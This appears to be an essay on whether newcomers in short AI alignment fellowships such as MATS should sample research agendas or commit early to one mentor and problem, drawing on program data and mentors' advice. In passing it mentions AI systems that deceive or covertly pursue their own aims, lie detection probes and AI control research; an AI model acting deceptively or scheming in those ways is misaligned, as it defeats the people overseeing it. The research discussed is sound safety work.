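# Exploration versus early specialization in short alignment research programs

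## Short alignment research programs and the choice they set

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the aim of AI alignment research as bringing the behavior of AI systems into line with human intentions and values, and adds that the risks from misalignment grow as the systems become more capable. Researchers disagree about where the main difficulty lies and what sort of work would overcome it, so the field consists of many separate research agendas, each with its own picture of the problem, methods and open questions.

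*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue from Arb Research, lists dozens of agendas, and two of them show how much agendas can differ. Pragmatic interpretability uses lightweight tools for reading and steering the internals of existing AI models to work on concrete safety problems, such as detecting deception. Agent foundations seeks philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions for concepts such as agency and optimization, which plans for aligning much stronger systems might need. A good week of work might produce a set of experiments on a running model in interpretability, or a definition or proof in agent foundations.

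Many newcomers enter this field through fellowships of about three months under an experienced researcher, mainly because supervisors are scarce. In late 2025 MATS's John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that organizations lack senior staff to train juniors even when they have the money to hire them. They therefore prefer candidates who have already worked with a trusted colleague, and a fellowship gives a known researcher several months to observe a newcomer's work. The essay *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a figure of 2,000 to 2,500 people graduating from such fellowships in 2026, and says many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

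### One program in 2026

MATS, which employs Teichman, has run since late 2021. The acronym, which once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and participants are now called "fellows" rather than "scholars". MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for its Summer 2026 cohort, its largest so far. The autumn cohort ran for ten weeks and finished on December 4, and the winter cohort will run for twelve, from January 19 to April 10, 2027.

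The MATS application for the winter cohort has several stages. Applicants fill in a general form and choose among seven tracks, broad areas such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy & Governance. Those who advance in the Empirical track take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. Applicants in every track then apply to particular streams, each made up of one or more mentors and the fellows working on those mentors' agenda. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching procedure then uses the mentors' and applicants' rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer.

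MATS fellows work 40 hours a week and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week within that time. A staff research manager follows the project and helps when it stalls. Most fellows scope their project with the mentor in the early weeks, a period that MATS says usually involves "refining or rethinking an initial project idea". Around the midpoint they submit a research plan, and at the end they present a poster at a symposium.

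MATS reported in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension phase, which lasts six to twelve months. Selection is based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their research plan and poster. MATS also estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. That is consistent with most extensions lasting six months, since three quarters of 26 weeks is 19.5 weeks per fellow, against 12 in the main phase. With twelve-month extensions, the share would be about three quarters. An applicant who picks a stream in September for a "three-month program" may therefore be choosing their work for the next fifteen months.

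### How much the application settles

So a fellow arrives with a mentor and usually an agenda. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) gives some figures on how this choice comes about. It is an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, on a website separate from MATS's own. Its page *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for Summer 2026, an offer rate of 5.7%.

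Most applicants who reached the stage of choosing streams chose several. Another page of the analysis, *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, covers 1,059 such applicants (the page on stages has only 804, so the counts are rough). The median applicant applied to between six and ten streams, and 302 people applied to more than ten. Mentors ranked 5.5% of those who applied to one or two streams and 26.8% of those who applied to eleven to fifteen. The analysis attributes most of that gap to stronger applicants applying to more streams. However, the number of streams has a larger standardized coefficient in its statistical model (0.28) than the applicant quality score (0.19), which does not fit this explanation well.

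Applying to ten streams already lets an applicant sample different research agendas, though only briefly. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how one applicant, who joined the Autumn 2026 cohort, answered 14 questions for nine streams in about a week. The answers took 20 to 25 hours, or between two and three hours per stream. The applicant found that thinking about varied topics helps people discover one that excites them, but regretted applying so widely and would now advise applying to three to five streams. A few hours of drafting a proposal can show applicants whether an agenda's questions interest them, but little about whether they would be good at the daily work.

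Applicants also don't fully control which stream they join. Eight of those nine streams turned the writer down. According to *Stream–applicant matching*, another page of the unsigned analysis, 40 of the 108 people who accepted offers for Summer 2026 joined their first-choice stream, and 66 in all joined one of their top three. Another 24, just over a fifth, began on the agenda of a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The remaining 18 had not ranked the stream they joined, often because they had submitted no ranking at all.

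Fellows can change research direction after they arrive. MATS said in 2023 that several had switched mentors when their research interests diverged. But switching takes time out of a short program, and anyone hoping for an extension needs an endorsement from a mentor who has seen enough of their work to give one.

### Depth, breadth and taste

MATS has its own vocabulary for what a newcomer should gain. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, name three dimensions on which the program both selects and trains people:

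- **Depth** is a thorough understanding of one specialist field of AI safety, with enough technical ability to do new research in it.
- **Breadth** is familiarity with the field's organizations and agendas, a large "toolbox" of theorems and knowledge from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature.
- **Taste**, or research taste, is good judgment about direction and strategy. It covers which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, and when to drop or change a line of research.

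For that cohort, MATS told prospective applicants that the ideal candidate would already know the field as broadly as someone who had finished an introductory alignment course, but it encouraged others to apply too. On its 2026 pages, MATS says that applicants need no prior experience in AI safety. The autumn fellow quoted above had published in mathematics and automated planning and had studied very little AI safety. Someone like that may be looking seriously at the research agendas for the first time when they apply.

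The training follows what MATS called in 2023 the "T-model of research". The model has three parts, two of them named after search methods in computer science. Breadth-first search, which looks at all the nearby options before going further down any of them, in the T-model means reviewing literature, collecting tools and noticing gaps. Depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes, here means forming testable hypotheses, learning the skills a project needs and carrying the research through. The third part is epistemology, by which MATS means methods for deciding what is worth doing. A researcher might identify a threat model (an account of how an AI system could come to cause harm), work backward from the desired result to a step that is possible now, or propose a solution and then try to break it.

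As MATS described it, the T-model leaves open whether newcomers should build breadth or depth first, and how much of each they need. The program's calendar favors depth first, because fellows start with a stream and a project. They gain breadth mostly alongside that work, through seminars, short talks by other fellows and shared meals. In 2023 MATS split streams up in its housing and discussion groups so that people with different agendas would mix.

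### Three activities called exploration

People who recommend that newcomers "explore" may mean quite different activities. One is *sampling*, which means trying several existing agendas, through reading or small projects, before choosing one. For example, a participant might spend one week on interpretability experiments and the next on a problem in agent foundations.

A participant can also try several projects inside one agenda, keeping the same mentor, methods and general picture of the problem. Much of what they learn on an abandoned project remains useful on the next, so this form of exploration sets them back the least. The five-week "exploration phase" for about 32 candidates described in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) takes place within a single mentor's stream, although its name could suggest a broader search.

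*Frame-finding* is the search for a new way to state the alignment problem, in the belief that it may be stated badly in all the existing agendas. Someone doing this may read widely across agendas without intending to join any. The organizations that MATS interviewed in 2025 mostly wanted "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Most of the technical organizations also expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. That forecast supports frame-finding. It supports a tour of existing agendas much less, because the tour could just as easily produce a well-informed Iterator.

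A participant can also commit to a mentor without yet committing to a problem. The 2026 stream descriptions from MATS, including those on its autumn page, show how much this varies.

| Stream | How the problem gets chosen |
|---|---|
| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors assign the direction; fellows have freedom over tactics |
| Science of scheming (AI systems that covertly pursue their own aims) | Mentors set the general direction; details may still be open at the start |
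| AI control (getting safe work out of models that may be untrustworthy) | The mentor proposes several projects; fellows may pitch their own |
| Agent foundations | Mentor and fellows discuss topics and aim to settle by week two |
| Anthropic and partner organizations | Researchers pitch projects; fellows try some for about a week, then receive an assignment |
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and fellow decide together; most fellows work on several projects, some with several mentors |

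In the cybersecurity stream, accepting the offer nearly determines which problem a fellow will work on. In the Anthropic stream, a fellow commits to a group of mentors whose work covers AI control, model internals, model welfare and security, so a week of trials can let the fellow sample different agendas without formally leaving the stream. An earlier MATS cohort had a similar mix. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that about a quarter of that cohort had full control over their research direction, about a quarter were given a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell somewhere between.

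### What the dispute turns on

Supporters of early specialization think a participant should choose one mentor and one problem at or near the start and spend nearly all of the program on that problem. Supporters of exploration would reserve some weeks for sampling research agendas. Supporters of frame-finding object to both approaches because the newcomer still chooses from agendas that other people have drawn up. A twelve-week program contains 480 hours of work and perhaps a dozen hours with the mentor, so time spent on one of these activities leaves less for the others.

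The choice between exploring and specializing early depends a good deal on how much skill transfers between agendas. If most of it does, participants still gain training from three weeks on an agenda they later drop. The streams' requirements suggest that transfer is partial. The agent foundations stream describes fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, while the AI control stream requires solid Python. *MATS fellow selection* reports a similar split between groups of streams, with interpretability mentors giving most weight to mathematics and research skills, and control and oversight mentors to software engineering and soft skills. But this is evidence about whom mentors pick, so it only indirectly indicates how much skill fellows carry from one agenda to another.

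Sampling would also shorten the main project, and Teichman's interviewees said that three-month projects are often already too brief to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Defenders of sampling have to show that a better-chosen project makes up for the lost weeks, or that participants can recover the time during the extension.

People also disagree about what mentors pass on. Working closely with one researcher may be the best way to acquire taste, which Teichman calls perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate. But it may also pass on the mentor's assumptions. Adopting a mentor's views on what matters without testing them is called deference. MATS has treated deference as a real risk, and in 2023 it advised fellows to "download but don't defer".

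Finally, whether to explore or specialize early may depend on whose benefit counts. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS picks mentors to form a "diverse portfolio of research bets", partly for their "exploration value", and then selects fellows to the mentors' specifications. The cohort therefore explores while each fellow specializes, and a fellow whose agenda fails has still helped the field learn that it doesn't work. The fellow may see this differently after spending up to fifteen months on it. Mentors have a stake as well, since 95% of those surveyed for that cohort said that an additional fellow would have taken time away from their own projects. Because MATS chooses from existing mentors, the cohort can only explore agendas that somebody already leads.

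## The case for committing early to one mentor and one problem

The case for early commitment is mainly about training. Its supporters can grant that newcomers will often pick the wrong agenda, because they think three months on a mediocre problem teaches more than a better problem with too little time left to work on it. The argument has four premises:

1. People learn research by doing it and getting feedback.
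2. Feedback on some skills arrives within hours, while feedback on the choice of problem takes months. A beginner should therefore borrow a problem and practice the fast skills first.
3. Mentors have little time, and they help most on their own agendas.
4. A finished piece of research opens up jobs.

If all four premises hold, a participant should take a problem from the mentor in the first days and stay with it to the end. The premises come from different people, some of whom would not accept the whole conclusion.

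### Learning the fast skills first

In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) tells newcomers to look for work with fast feedback, which usually means a concrete project rather than more reading. He is wary of juniors who want to do purely conceptual research, and advises them to assume such research is useless until it leads to code or a theorem. Beginners who only read have few chances to discover their misunderstandings, while those who write code can discover one the same day when a program crashes.

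The essay *a model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with people who had done good research, suggests that feedback in research is worse than in programming or startups, which makes research harder to learn.

Neel Nanda has turned this difficulty into an order of study. He leads the team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand AI models through their internals. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he had mentored about 50 people in four years. In 2025 he sorted research skills by how long people wait to find out whether they did well:

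- **Minutes to hours:** writing, running and debugging experiments, and interpreting a single result.
- **Days:** understanding the main concepts, exploring a problem without getting stuck, and writing up results.
- **Weeks:** choosing the next experiment, deciding whether to continue or change direction, and recognizing a bad idea without spending a project on it.
- **Months:** coming up with good research ideas, which Nanda regards as the core of research taste.

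The boundaries are rough. Someone can learn in an afternoon how to run an experiment but need weeks to learn to spot a subtle bug that makes the result meaningless.

Researchers choose a question, explore it, test hypotheses and then write up what they found, but Nanda has beginners practice exploring and testing first and leave choosing questions and polished write-ups for later. When a project starts with a skill that takes a long time to learn, he tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

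This advice is more persuasive when the program is short. In a twelve-week program with 480 hours of work, a participant could practice a skill several hundred times if each attempt gives a result within an hour, but only 60 times if the result takes a day and twelve times if it takes a week. If it takes a month to learn whether a research idea was good, the participant can test at most three ideas, one after another.

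Mentors can help participants learn the slow skills faster. Nanda suggests that before each meeting, participants write down what they expect the mentor to say, then ask about any differences. They can also score a list of ideas out of ten before they see the mentor's scores. He compares this to training a neural network on labeled examples, which is faster than leaving it to learn by trial and error. But a participant who learns to predict the mentor this way will also pick up the mentor's mistakes.

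Nanda also wrote his advice in *How I Think About My Research Process* for people in interpretability, though he hopes it will help in any empirical science with short feedback loops, and "possibly even beyond that". In agent foundations, a colleague may find the gap in a proof within a day, but it could take years to learn that a definition of agency fails to capture what matters. The advice to start with the skills that have fast feedback is therefore weaker there.

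### Why the mentor's own problem

Ngo calls alignment "mentorship-constrained" and thinks people with little research experience should make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. In the summer of 2023, shortly after he gave this advice, MATS had 15 mentors for 60 participants, or four participants per mentor (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). The Summer 2026 ratio is 1.2 fellows per mentor, although some streams have several mentors who share the same fellows.

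The scarcity of mentors still affects who gets a place, since MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants. How participants should spend their weeks depends instead on how much of a mentor's attention they get, and MATS guarantees only an hour a week. A participant who changes mentors after three weeks has used a quarter of the guaranteed hours on the first mentor's agenda.

In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) says beginners should also take their mentor's problem, because supervisors give plenty of feedback on topics that interest them, while beginners who pursue their own ideas usually get little mentorship. He tells people doing their first research projects not to worry about whether the topic helps with alignment.

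Much of what mentors do also depends on knowing the area. They point out earlier work, know which comparisons a skeptical reader will ask for, and recognize results that look convincing but are wrong. An interpretability researcher would do these things less well for a project on definitions of agency. Other help depends less on the topic. For instance, Nanda thinks pressing people to abandon a failing direction is one of the most valuable things he does for MATS participants.

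The shortage of mentors may also be partly a shortage of famous ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that junior researchers, including people who joined his team in the previous six months, can often mentor newcomers well and have more time for it. Rogers-Smith recommends supervisors who have time, and they tend not to be the most famous. If they are right, participants who leave a stream can probably find another mentor, but they still lose the person who knows their work best.

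### What finished work is worth

Nanda describes hiring as a bet that managers make with little information, on applicants who all want to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and he thinks the best evidence is a record of completed projects. He also says that people completely new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months in his stream.

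Rogers-Smith gives a rough idea of what employers and universities wanted in 2022. An applicant needed about one workshop paper as first author and one conference paper as roughly third author to have a decent chance at a top-20 PhD program in machine learning. DeepMind said it would probably interview aspiring research engineers who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, which is most of a twelve-week program.

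It is harder to show that the finished paper gets people hired. 80,000 Hours says that seven of Nanda's former mentees are doing important work at frontier AI companies, and that several more are in government or regulatory roles. But Nanda chooses his participants from many applicants, and people who can finish a paper in three months may have been employable already. The evidence of ability also doesn't have to be a conference paper. Nanda thinks blog posts are a fine way to start, and that people overestimate the standard for workshop papers. A participant who only needs a solid write-up has some weeks to spare for exploration.

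The need to finish can also distort the work. Nanda warns researchers against straining for a positive result because they believe nothing else is worth sharing, and says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results. A participant with one problem and a fixed end date is more tempted to strain for a positive result than someone who can switch problems.

### Twelve weeks on one problem

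Suppose a participant named Lena has a master's degree in physics, writes decent Python and has never worked on AI safety. Her mentor studies probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is lying. On her first day, he asks her to investigate whether a probe that detects short false statements also detects when a model misleads someone over a long conversation.

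Lena spends the first two weeks reproducing a published probe on a newer model. At first the probe does no better than chance. On the second afternoon she finds that her code has been reading the model's activity at the wrong word, and fixes it. In weeks three and four she builds a set of misleading conversations. Her mentor has seen bad datasets ruin other projects, so he tells her to read a random sample. Many of the "lies" turn out to be role-play the user asked for, and she has to rebuild the set.

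By week five she has found that the probe catches most of the short lies and few of the long ones. Before the next meeting she predicts that her mentor will ask for more data. Instead, he asks whether another AI model could catch the lies just by reading the conversation. She tries it, and the other model catches more lies than the probe.

This spoils the paper she had in mind. Her research plan is due in week six, and she is tempted to build a more elaborate probe. Her mentor persuades her to look instead for lies that the probe catches and the other model misses. She finds a small group of them, spends weeks seven to ten checking that they are real, and uses the last two weeks for a write-up and a poster. Her mentor endorses her for the extension.

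By the end, Lena has run several hundred experiments and had twelve meetings. She has helped change a research question once but has never chosen one from scratch, and she doesn't know whether she would have been better at agent foundations. But if she had spent the first three weeks trying other agendas, her mentor's awkward question would have come in week eight, leaving only four weeks for the part of the project that taught her the most.

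### Whether the skill carries over

Lena's training is more useful if she can apply it to other agendas. Ngo writes that most of the best researchers and mentors don't yet work on alignment, so a newcomer may find the best mentor outside the field. His advice only makes sense if research skill carries over from one subject to another. But if it does, participants also lose less by sampling agendas, because they keep much of what they learn on an agenda they later drop.

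Supporters of early commitment can answer that the most useful lessons come late in a project. Lena might learn to set up experiments in each of three short trials, but never get far enough for a simple comparison to overturn her result. Nanda's own plan for beginners only partly supports this answer. It keeps them within interpretability, but has them do a series of mini-projects before a long one.

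The fast skills probably carry over better than taste does. Debugging code and reading experimental results are much the same in interpretability and in AI control. Nanda says taste often translates poorly from other fields, and he tells experienced researchers entering interpretability to expect to relearn some of their instincts. This is only one mentor's impression. If he is right, Lena could move to AI control with most of her practical skills intact but would have to rebuild some of her judgment about what to try.

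She may have to do that even if she stays, because agendas change. Nanda used to be excited about reverse-engineering models completely, but by 2025 he thought that goal was basically doomed and favored more practical uses of interpretability. Someone he had trained on the older agenda would have lost its goal but kept some of its methods. One is activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Nanda still considers it essential for beginners.

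Specializing early can also lead to broader work. Ngo advises people entering AI governance research to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it. He expects them to branch out gradually from there, and thinks that broad strategy research goes much better with detailed expertise behind it. He finds it plausible that a newcomer could advance the state of knowledge on such a topic within six months, although most programs last only half that long.

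### Who needs taste early

A participant who takes a problem from someone else gets less practice at choosing one, but how much that matters depends on the job they want. In *FAQ*, Shah (2021) distinguished research leads, who often set agendas, from research helpers, who generally carry out projects that leads propose. Rogers-Smith adapted the distinction, renamed the helpers "contributors" and listed what each role requires.

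| Role | Main work | Research taste | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Carrying out other people's projects | Moderate | Strong programming, moderate knowledge of alignment |
| Empirical lead | Proposing and leading experimental projects | Strong | Moderate programming, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning |
| Theoretical lead | Proposing and leading mathematical or conceptual projects | Extremely strong | Strong knowledge of alignment |

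For a future empirical contributor, working on a mentor's problem is close to practice for the job. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* suggests that strong software engineers could apply for such roles right away, even without a background in machine learning. Theoretical research has few comparable jobs. In May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of theoretical contributor roles at only one organization, the Alignment Research Center. A newcomer to agent foundations would therefore probably have to become a lead and would need research taste sooner, in an area with little empirical feedback.

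The two roles also overlap. Contributors make some decisions about how a project proceeds, and Rogers-Smith noted that the boundary was dissolving at Anthropic and OpenAI. AI coding tools may weaken it further. Nanda thinks deep engineering skill will be much harder to automate than shallow skill, but many of the fast skills on his list are fairly shallow. As AI does more of that work, beginners have less reason to spend three months on it before they start practicing judgment.

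Nanda's experience as a mentor also gives beginners a reason to choose for themselves. He often mentors people who start out far too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps them. Lena doesn't get this lesson if she works on her mentor's idea.

Advocates of early commitment reply that beginners can't learn much from a failed idea until they can carry one out competently. If the probe had been Lena's own idea, she might have taken its chance-level results as evidence against the idea, when the fault was in her code. Once she can rule out such errors, she can learn something about an idea from its failure. This is a good argument for borrowing a problem, but only the first one. Most MATS fellows go on to the extension phase, which is long enough for them to try a problem of their own.

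### Learning from a mentor without deferring

Participants who learn by imitating a mentor's judgment also risk deferring too much. In May 2023 MATS responded to the criticism that programs like it were bringing too many "naive or overly deferent viewpoints" into the field. It said its participants had far more contact with their peers than with their mentors, which it thought encouraged them to examine assumptions. One month in, they also had to submit a research plan that set out a threat model and explained how the project would help.

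A commenter objected that naivety and deference are nearly opposite faults. The commenter argued that naive views spread partly because beginners rely on each other instead of learning from experienced researchers, so in a sense these views come from too little deference. The commenter thought discouraging deference did more harm than keeping it as the default. If the field is making any progress, some people must know more than newcomers, who should at least begin by deferring to them. On this view, the contact with peers that MATS offered as a safeguard could make things worse.

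Ryan Kidd of MATS replied by describing two ways a program could fail. In the first, nobody absorbs the experts' models of the problem, so the field fills with naive, overconfident opinions. It probably loses originality too, since novices may keep making the same basic mistakes. MATS therefore selects people for their ability to absorb a mentor's models, and at the time it generally did not accept anyone without a mentor. In the second, everybody absorbs those models and defers to them, so the field becomes "paradigm-locked" and stops questioning its assumptions. MATS tries to prevent this by having participants examine their assumptions and debate with their peers. Kidd called the lack of expert knowledge the first-order failure and excessive deference the second-order one. This suggests that newcomers should learn a mentor's views before criticizing them, which favors early commitment.

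The commenter gives a good reason to learn from experienced people, but a weaker reason to defer to a particular mentor. Mentors disagree about what the main difficulty of alignment is, so a participant who defers to one of them is siding against others. Many fellows also don't get their first-choice stream, so the choice of mentor isn't entirely theirs.

Kidd's remedy also has an incentive problem, because participants have to question the assumptions of a mentor whose endorsement they need for an extension. MATS has support staff partly so that participants can raise problems they would not take to their mentor, but the staff cannot provide that endorsement.

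Participants can still defer to their mentors on some questions and not others. Lena's mentor has seen bad datasets ruin several projects, so she has good reason to trust him when he tells her to check hers. He has had no comparable feedback on whether lie detection will keep advanced AI systems safe, so she has much less reason to take his word on that.

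## The case for sampling several agendas first

Neither Lena nor her mentor had good evidence that lie detection will matter for advanced AI. Supporters of sampling think newcomers should look into such questions before spending months on one agenda. They argue that newcomers know little about which agendas are sound or would suit them, and that experts disagree too much for newcomers to rely on a first mentor's opinion. The choice of a first project is also hard to reverse, because the contacts, papers and job offers it brings lead to the next one. On this view, even participants who return to their original agenda gain something, because comparing agendas and dropping weak projects is practice in research taste.

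These points support different kinds of sampling. People who don't know whether they would be good at the work should try some of it, while those who doubt that an agenda is sound would probably learn more by reading its critics.

### What newcomers don't know

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, warn that without better guidance new entrants may drift toward the most visible labs and the prevailing research paradigms, at the expense of less publicized work that could do more good. This concern was a reason for their survey, and they did not measure it, but it is plausible because newcomers hear most about the agendas that already have the most people.

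Neel Nanda sees a related problem in interpretability, where some lines of research are popular for a year or so before their limitations become clear. Newcomers who learn the field from its papers often take up these lines after most researchers have moved on. A mentor can prevent this mistake, so here the newcomer's ignorance is a reason to commit early. But mentors are less neutral when judging whether their own agenda as a whole is a fad.

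Participants don't always learn more about other agendas during the program. One former participant, commenting on the Summer 2023 retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, said MATS had led them to concentrate on a few areas, which had plausibly reduced their understanding of the major agendas. MATS thought forgetting was a good explanation, because participants had first rated their understanding right after a broad introductory course. Such cases seem to be exceptions, since participants in the next cohort reported greater breadth on average.

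### When the experts disagree

Newcomers to alignment who want to rely on expert judgment will find that the experts often disagree. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate research areas in their own fields on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven of them rated the importance of "feature and circuit analysis", which tries to work out which parts of a model produce a given behavior. Only two sets of ratings fit the published mean (3.43) and variance (2.95). In one, five experts agreed that the work was important and two strongly disagreed. In the other, four agreed and three disagreed. Neither set includes a neutral rating. Experts agreed much more about testing and applying interpretability methods, where the published figures imply that seven of eight raters thought the work important and the eighth was neutral.

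Seven or eight raters are too few to represent the field. But they had all picked interpretability as an area they knew, so the split over circuits didn't come from outsiders who reject the whole approach. Because nobody had to rate fields they had dismissed, the survey may understate how much experts disagree.

Two prominent interpretability teams have had this kind of disagreement. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They made the autoencoders reproduce that activity more accurately, but felt that this taught them little about what the tools were good for. They learned far more by trying them on concrete tasks, where the results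 were often disappointing.

The same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, defended the goal they had dropped. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compared his team's work with a well-known 2022 result that explained one simple behavior using more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models built to be easier to interpret. Gao concedes that complete understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify trying.

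Both sides want frequent empirical feedback, but they disagree about which measurements to trust. Nanda's team prefers practical tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Gao prefers increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation fully accounts for what the model does, and says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared later that month, argued that each side was right about something important but had also missed something. Mentors who had read the same papers could teach a newcomer any of these three views.

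Experts are also divided on whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools, which matters for Lena's lie detector. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a panel of 14 researchers gave the claim that they will an average rating of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a wide spread, while 84% of the wider community voters agreed with it. The panel is a poor sample of interpretability specialists, because by one commenter's count about half of its members work mainly on animal welfare, digital sentience or the risk of extreme suffering.

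Experienced researchers can also be wrong about a whole area. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a researcher recalls that generating text used to be a niche topic and now practically defines AI, and that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest topic in 2022. Because of these changes, the researcher worries about steering people away from topics that turn out to matter. Mentors have the same reason to be careful about telling newcomers to skip another agenda.

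All this weakens the case for taking a mentor's word, but it doesn't show that newcomers can do better by judging the agendas themselves. If Nanda and Gao can't settle their disagreement after years of work on interpretability, Lena won't settle it in two weeks. But she could learn each side's main reasons and what evidence would change their minds. Then she would know which of her mentor's assumptions to watch as her results came in. The disagreement also gives her a reason to put more weight on fit, which she can learn something about in a few weeks.

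One critic of Gao's post thought complete understanding was unattainable but still wanted the field's portfolio to include most of the ambitious agendas. This is sensible advice for the field, because funders can split their money between the two approaches. But Lena has only twelve weeks, and it doesn't help her choose between them.

### How hard it is to undo a first choice

Rocket and colleagues report that the median participant in the Winter 2023-24 MATS cohort made five professional connections and found five potential collaborators. Many of these people probably work on problems similar to the participant's, although MATS tries to mix its streams. A newcomer who later changes agendas keeps the friendships but may need new collaborators.

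Changing direction in MATS becomes much harder around the midpoint, when participants submit a research plan that partly determines who gets an extension. Someone who discovers in week eight that they would rather work on AI control has to either continue with the old agenda or ask for six more months based on work they have barely started. Most sampling therefore has to happen before the plan is due if it is going to affect what a participant does in the extension.

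Some people change agendas successfully. Jesse Hoogland joined MATS in a stream on deceptive AI, became interested there in how AI systems develop during training, and went on to lead Timaeus, an organization that studies this development. Nanda's team found that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers carried over well to other safety problems. But that team changed direction together, and its members kept their jobs and reputations, whereas a newcomer who leaves a stream also leaves the researcher who can best vouch for them. Successful changes are also easier to hear about than failed ones, so these examples show that people can undo an early choice, but not how often they succeed.

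### Learning taste by dropping projects

Some MATS mentors play down research output and encourage participants to change topics often to develop better taste. MATS described this practice when a reader of its Summer 2023 retrospective asked which research from the program was the most valuable, and said it expected to have more impact through participants' later careers. It gave no results for those mentors' streams, so the reply shows only that some experienced researchers believe in the method.

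A commenter in the same discussion said that a participant could do excellent work on several ready-made projects from a mentor without learning to form ideas or choose between many directions. The commenter still considered good output a fairly reliable sign of ability, but Lena's poster is little evidence of how well she would choose a problem.

Nanda's plan for people learning interpretability also has them abandon many projects. After at most a month on the basics, they spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and take at least an hour after each one to work out what they should have done differently. Later they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop the project at the end of a sprint unless it looks truly promising. At two or three days per project, a participant could start and judge about eight projects in a month.

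People who drop a project after three days seldom find out whether it would have worked, so they practice making the decision but get little feedback on it. Mentors can say what they would have done. Going back to one or two of the dropped projects would be a better check, but it takes time.

These projects also stay within interpretability, so they give practice at choosing experiments and noticing dead ends there. Choosing between interpretability and agent foundations requires comparing their theories of change, the accounts of how each would eventually make AI safer. Three days of experiments won't test a theory of change, so pivoting between small projects trains only part of the judgment that sampling is supposed to develop.

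### Can judgment rub off in three months?

Supporters of early specialization expect participants to pick up much of this judgment from their mentor. Roman Leventov doubted that a short program gave them enough time to do so. In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), he argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy and methodology of science. He wrote that the field has no agreed framework and that independent researchers usually can't afford the repeated experiments that let AI companies catch some of their mistakes.

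Universities expect students to absorb research judgment from their advisors and peers by "osmosis." Leventov considered this a poor method even there, because it depends so much on the advisor's own judgment, but university students at least have several years with an advisor, while MATS participants have only a few months in the program. He therefore wanted the program to teach methodology and research strategy directly, in seminars. He found only two seminars from the previous cohort that touched on these subjects: a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

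Several people who replied to Leventov's letter disagreed with him. He had dismissed engineering practice as little use to most alignment researchers, but one commenter defended it because it forces people to think concretely and because quick software experiments make it harder to be wrong. Leventov answered that learning from one's own mistakes is inefficient, and that theoretical researchers would gain more by studying other people's. The same commenter thought he should have argued for his more contentious assumptions before asking MATS to change anything. Another said that scientists in established fields often spend years on toy problems to improve their thinking, and that many MATS projects served the same purpose.

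MATS replied that it had already run several workshops on research strategy and had staff who discussed strategy with participants one to one. Leventov accepted that MATS was already doing most of what he had suggested. But MATS also said that mentors had the final say over the projects and training they offered, and that the general curriculum was optional. A participant with a demanding mentor could easily miss the workshops.

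Another objection was that MATS also prepares people for jobs at existing organizations. Leventov agreed that someone who joins a team with a clear agenda needs philosophy of science much less. His argument therefore applies mainly to future research leads and independent researchers.

If Leventov is right about osmosis, his argument weakens the case for early specialization but does little to support sampling. Someone who can't absorb a mentor's judgment in three months will absorb even less from four mentors in three weeks each. He proposed explicit teaching as the remedy, and participants can get that without leaving their stream. For example, Lena predicts her mentor's comments before each meeting, which turns her vague sense of his judgment into something she can check.

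The letter also shows how risky it is to choose an agenda by argument alone. Leventov thought newcomers paid far too much attention to large language models, and cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's prediction that within five years nobody would be using the kind then dominant. More than three years later, these models are still at the center of AI, so a participant who followed the letter's advice in 2023 would have prepared for a change that has not happened yet.

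### What each kind of sample can show

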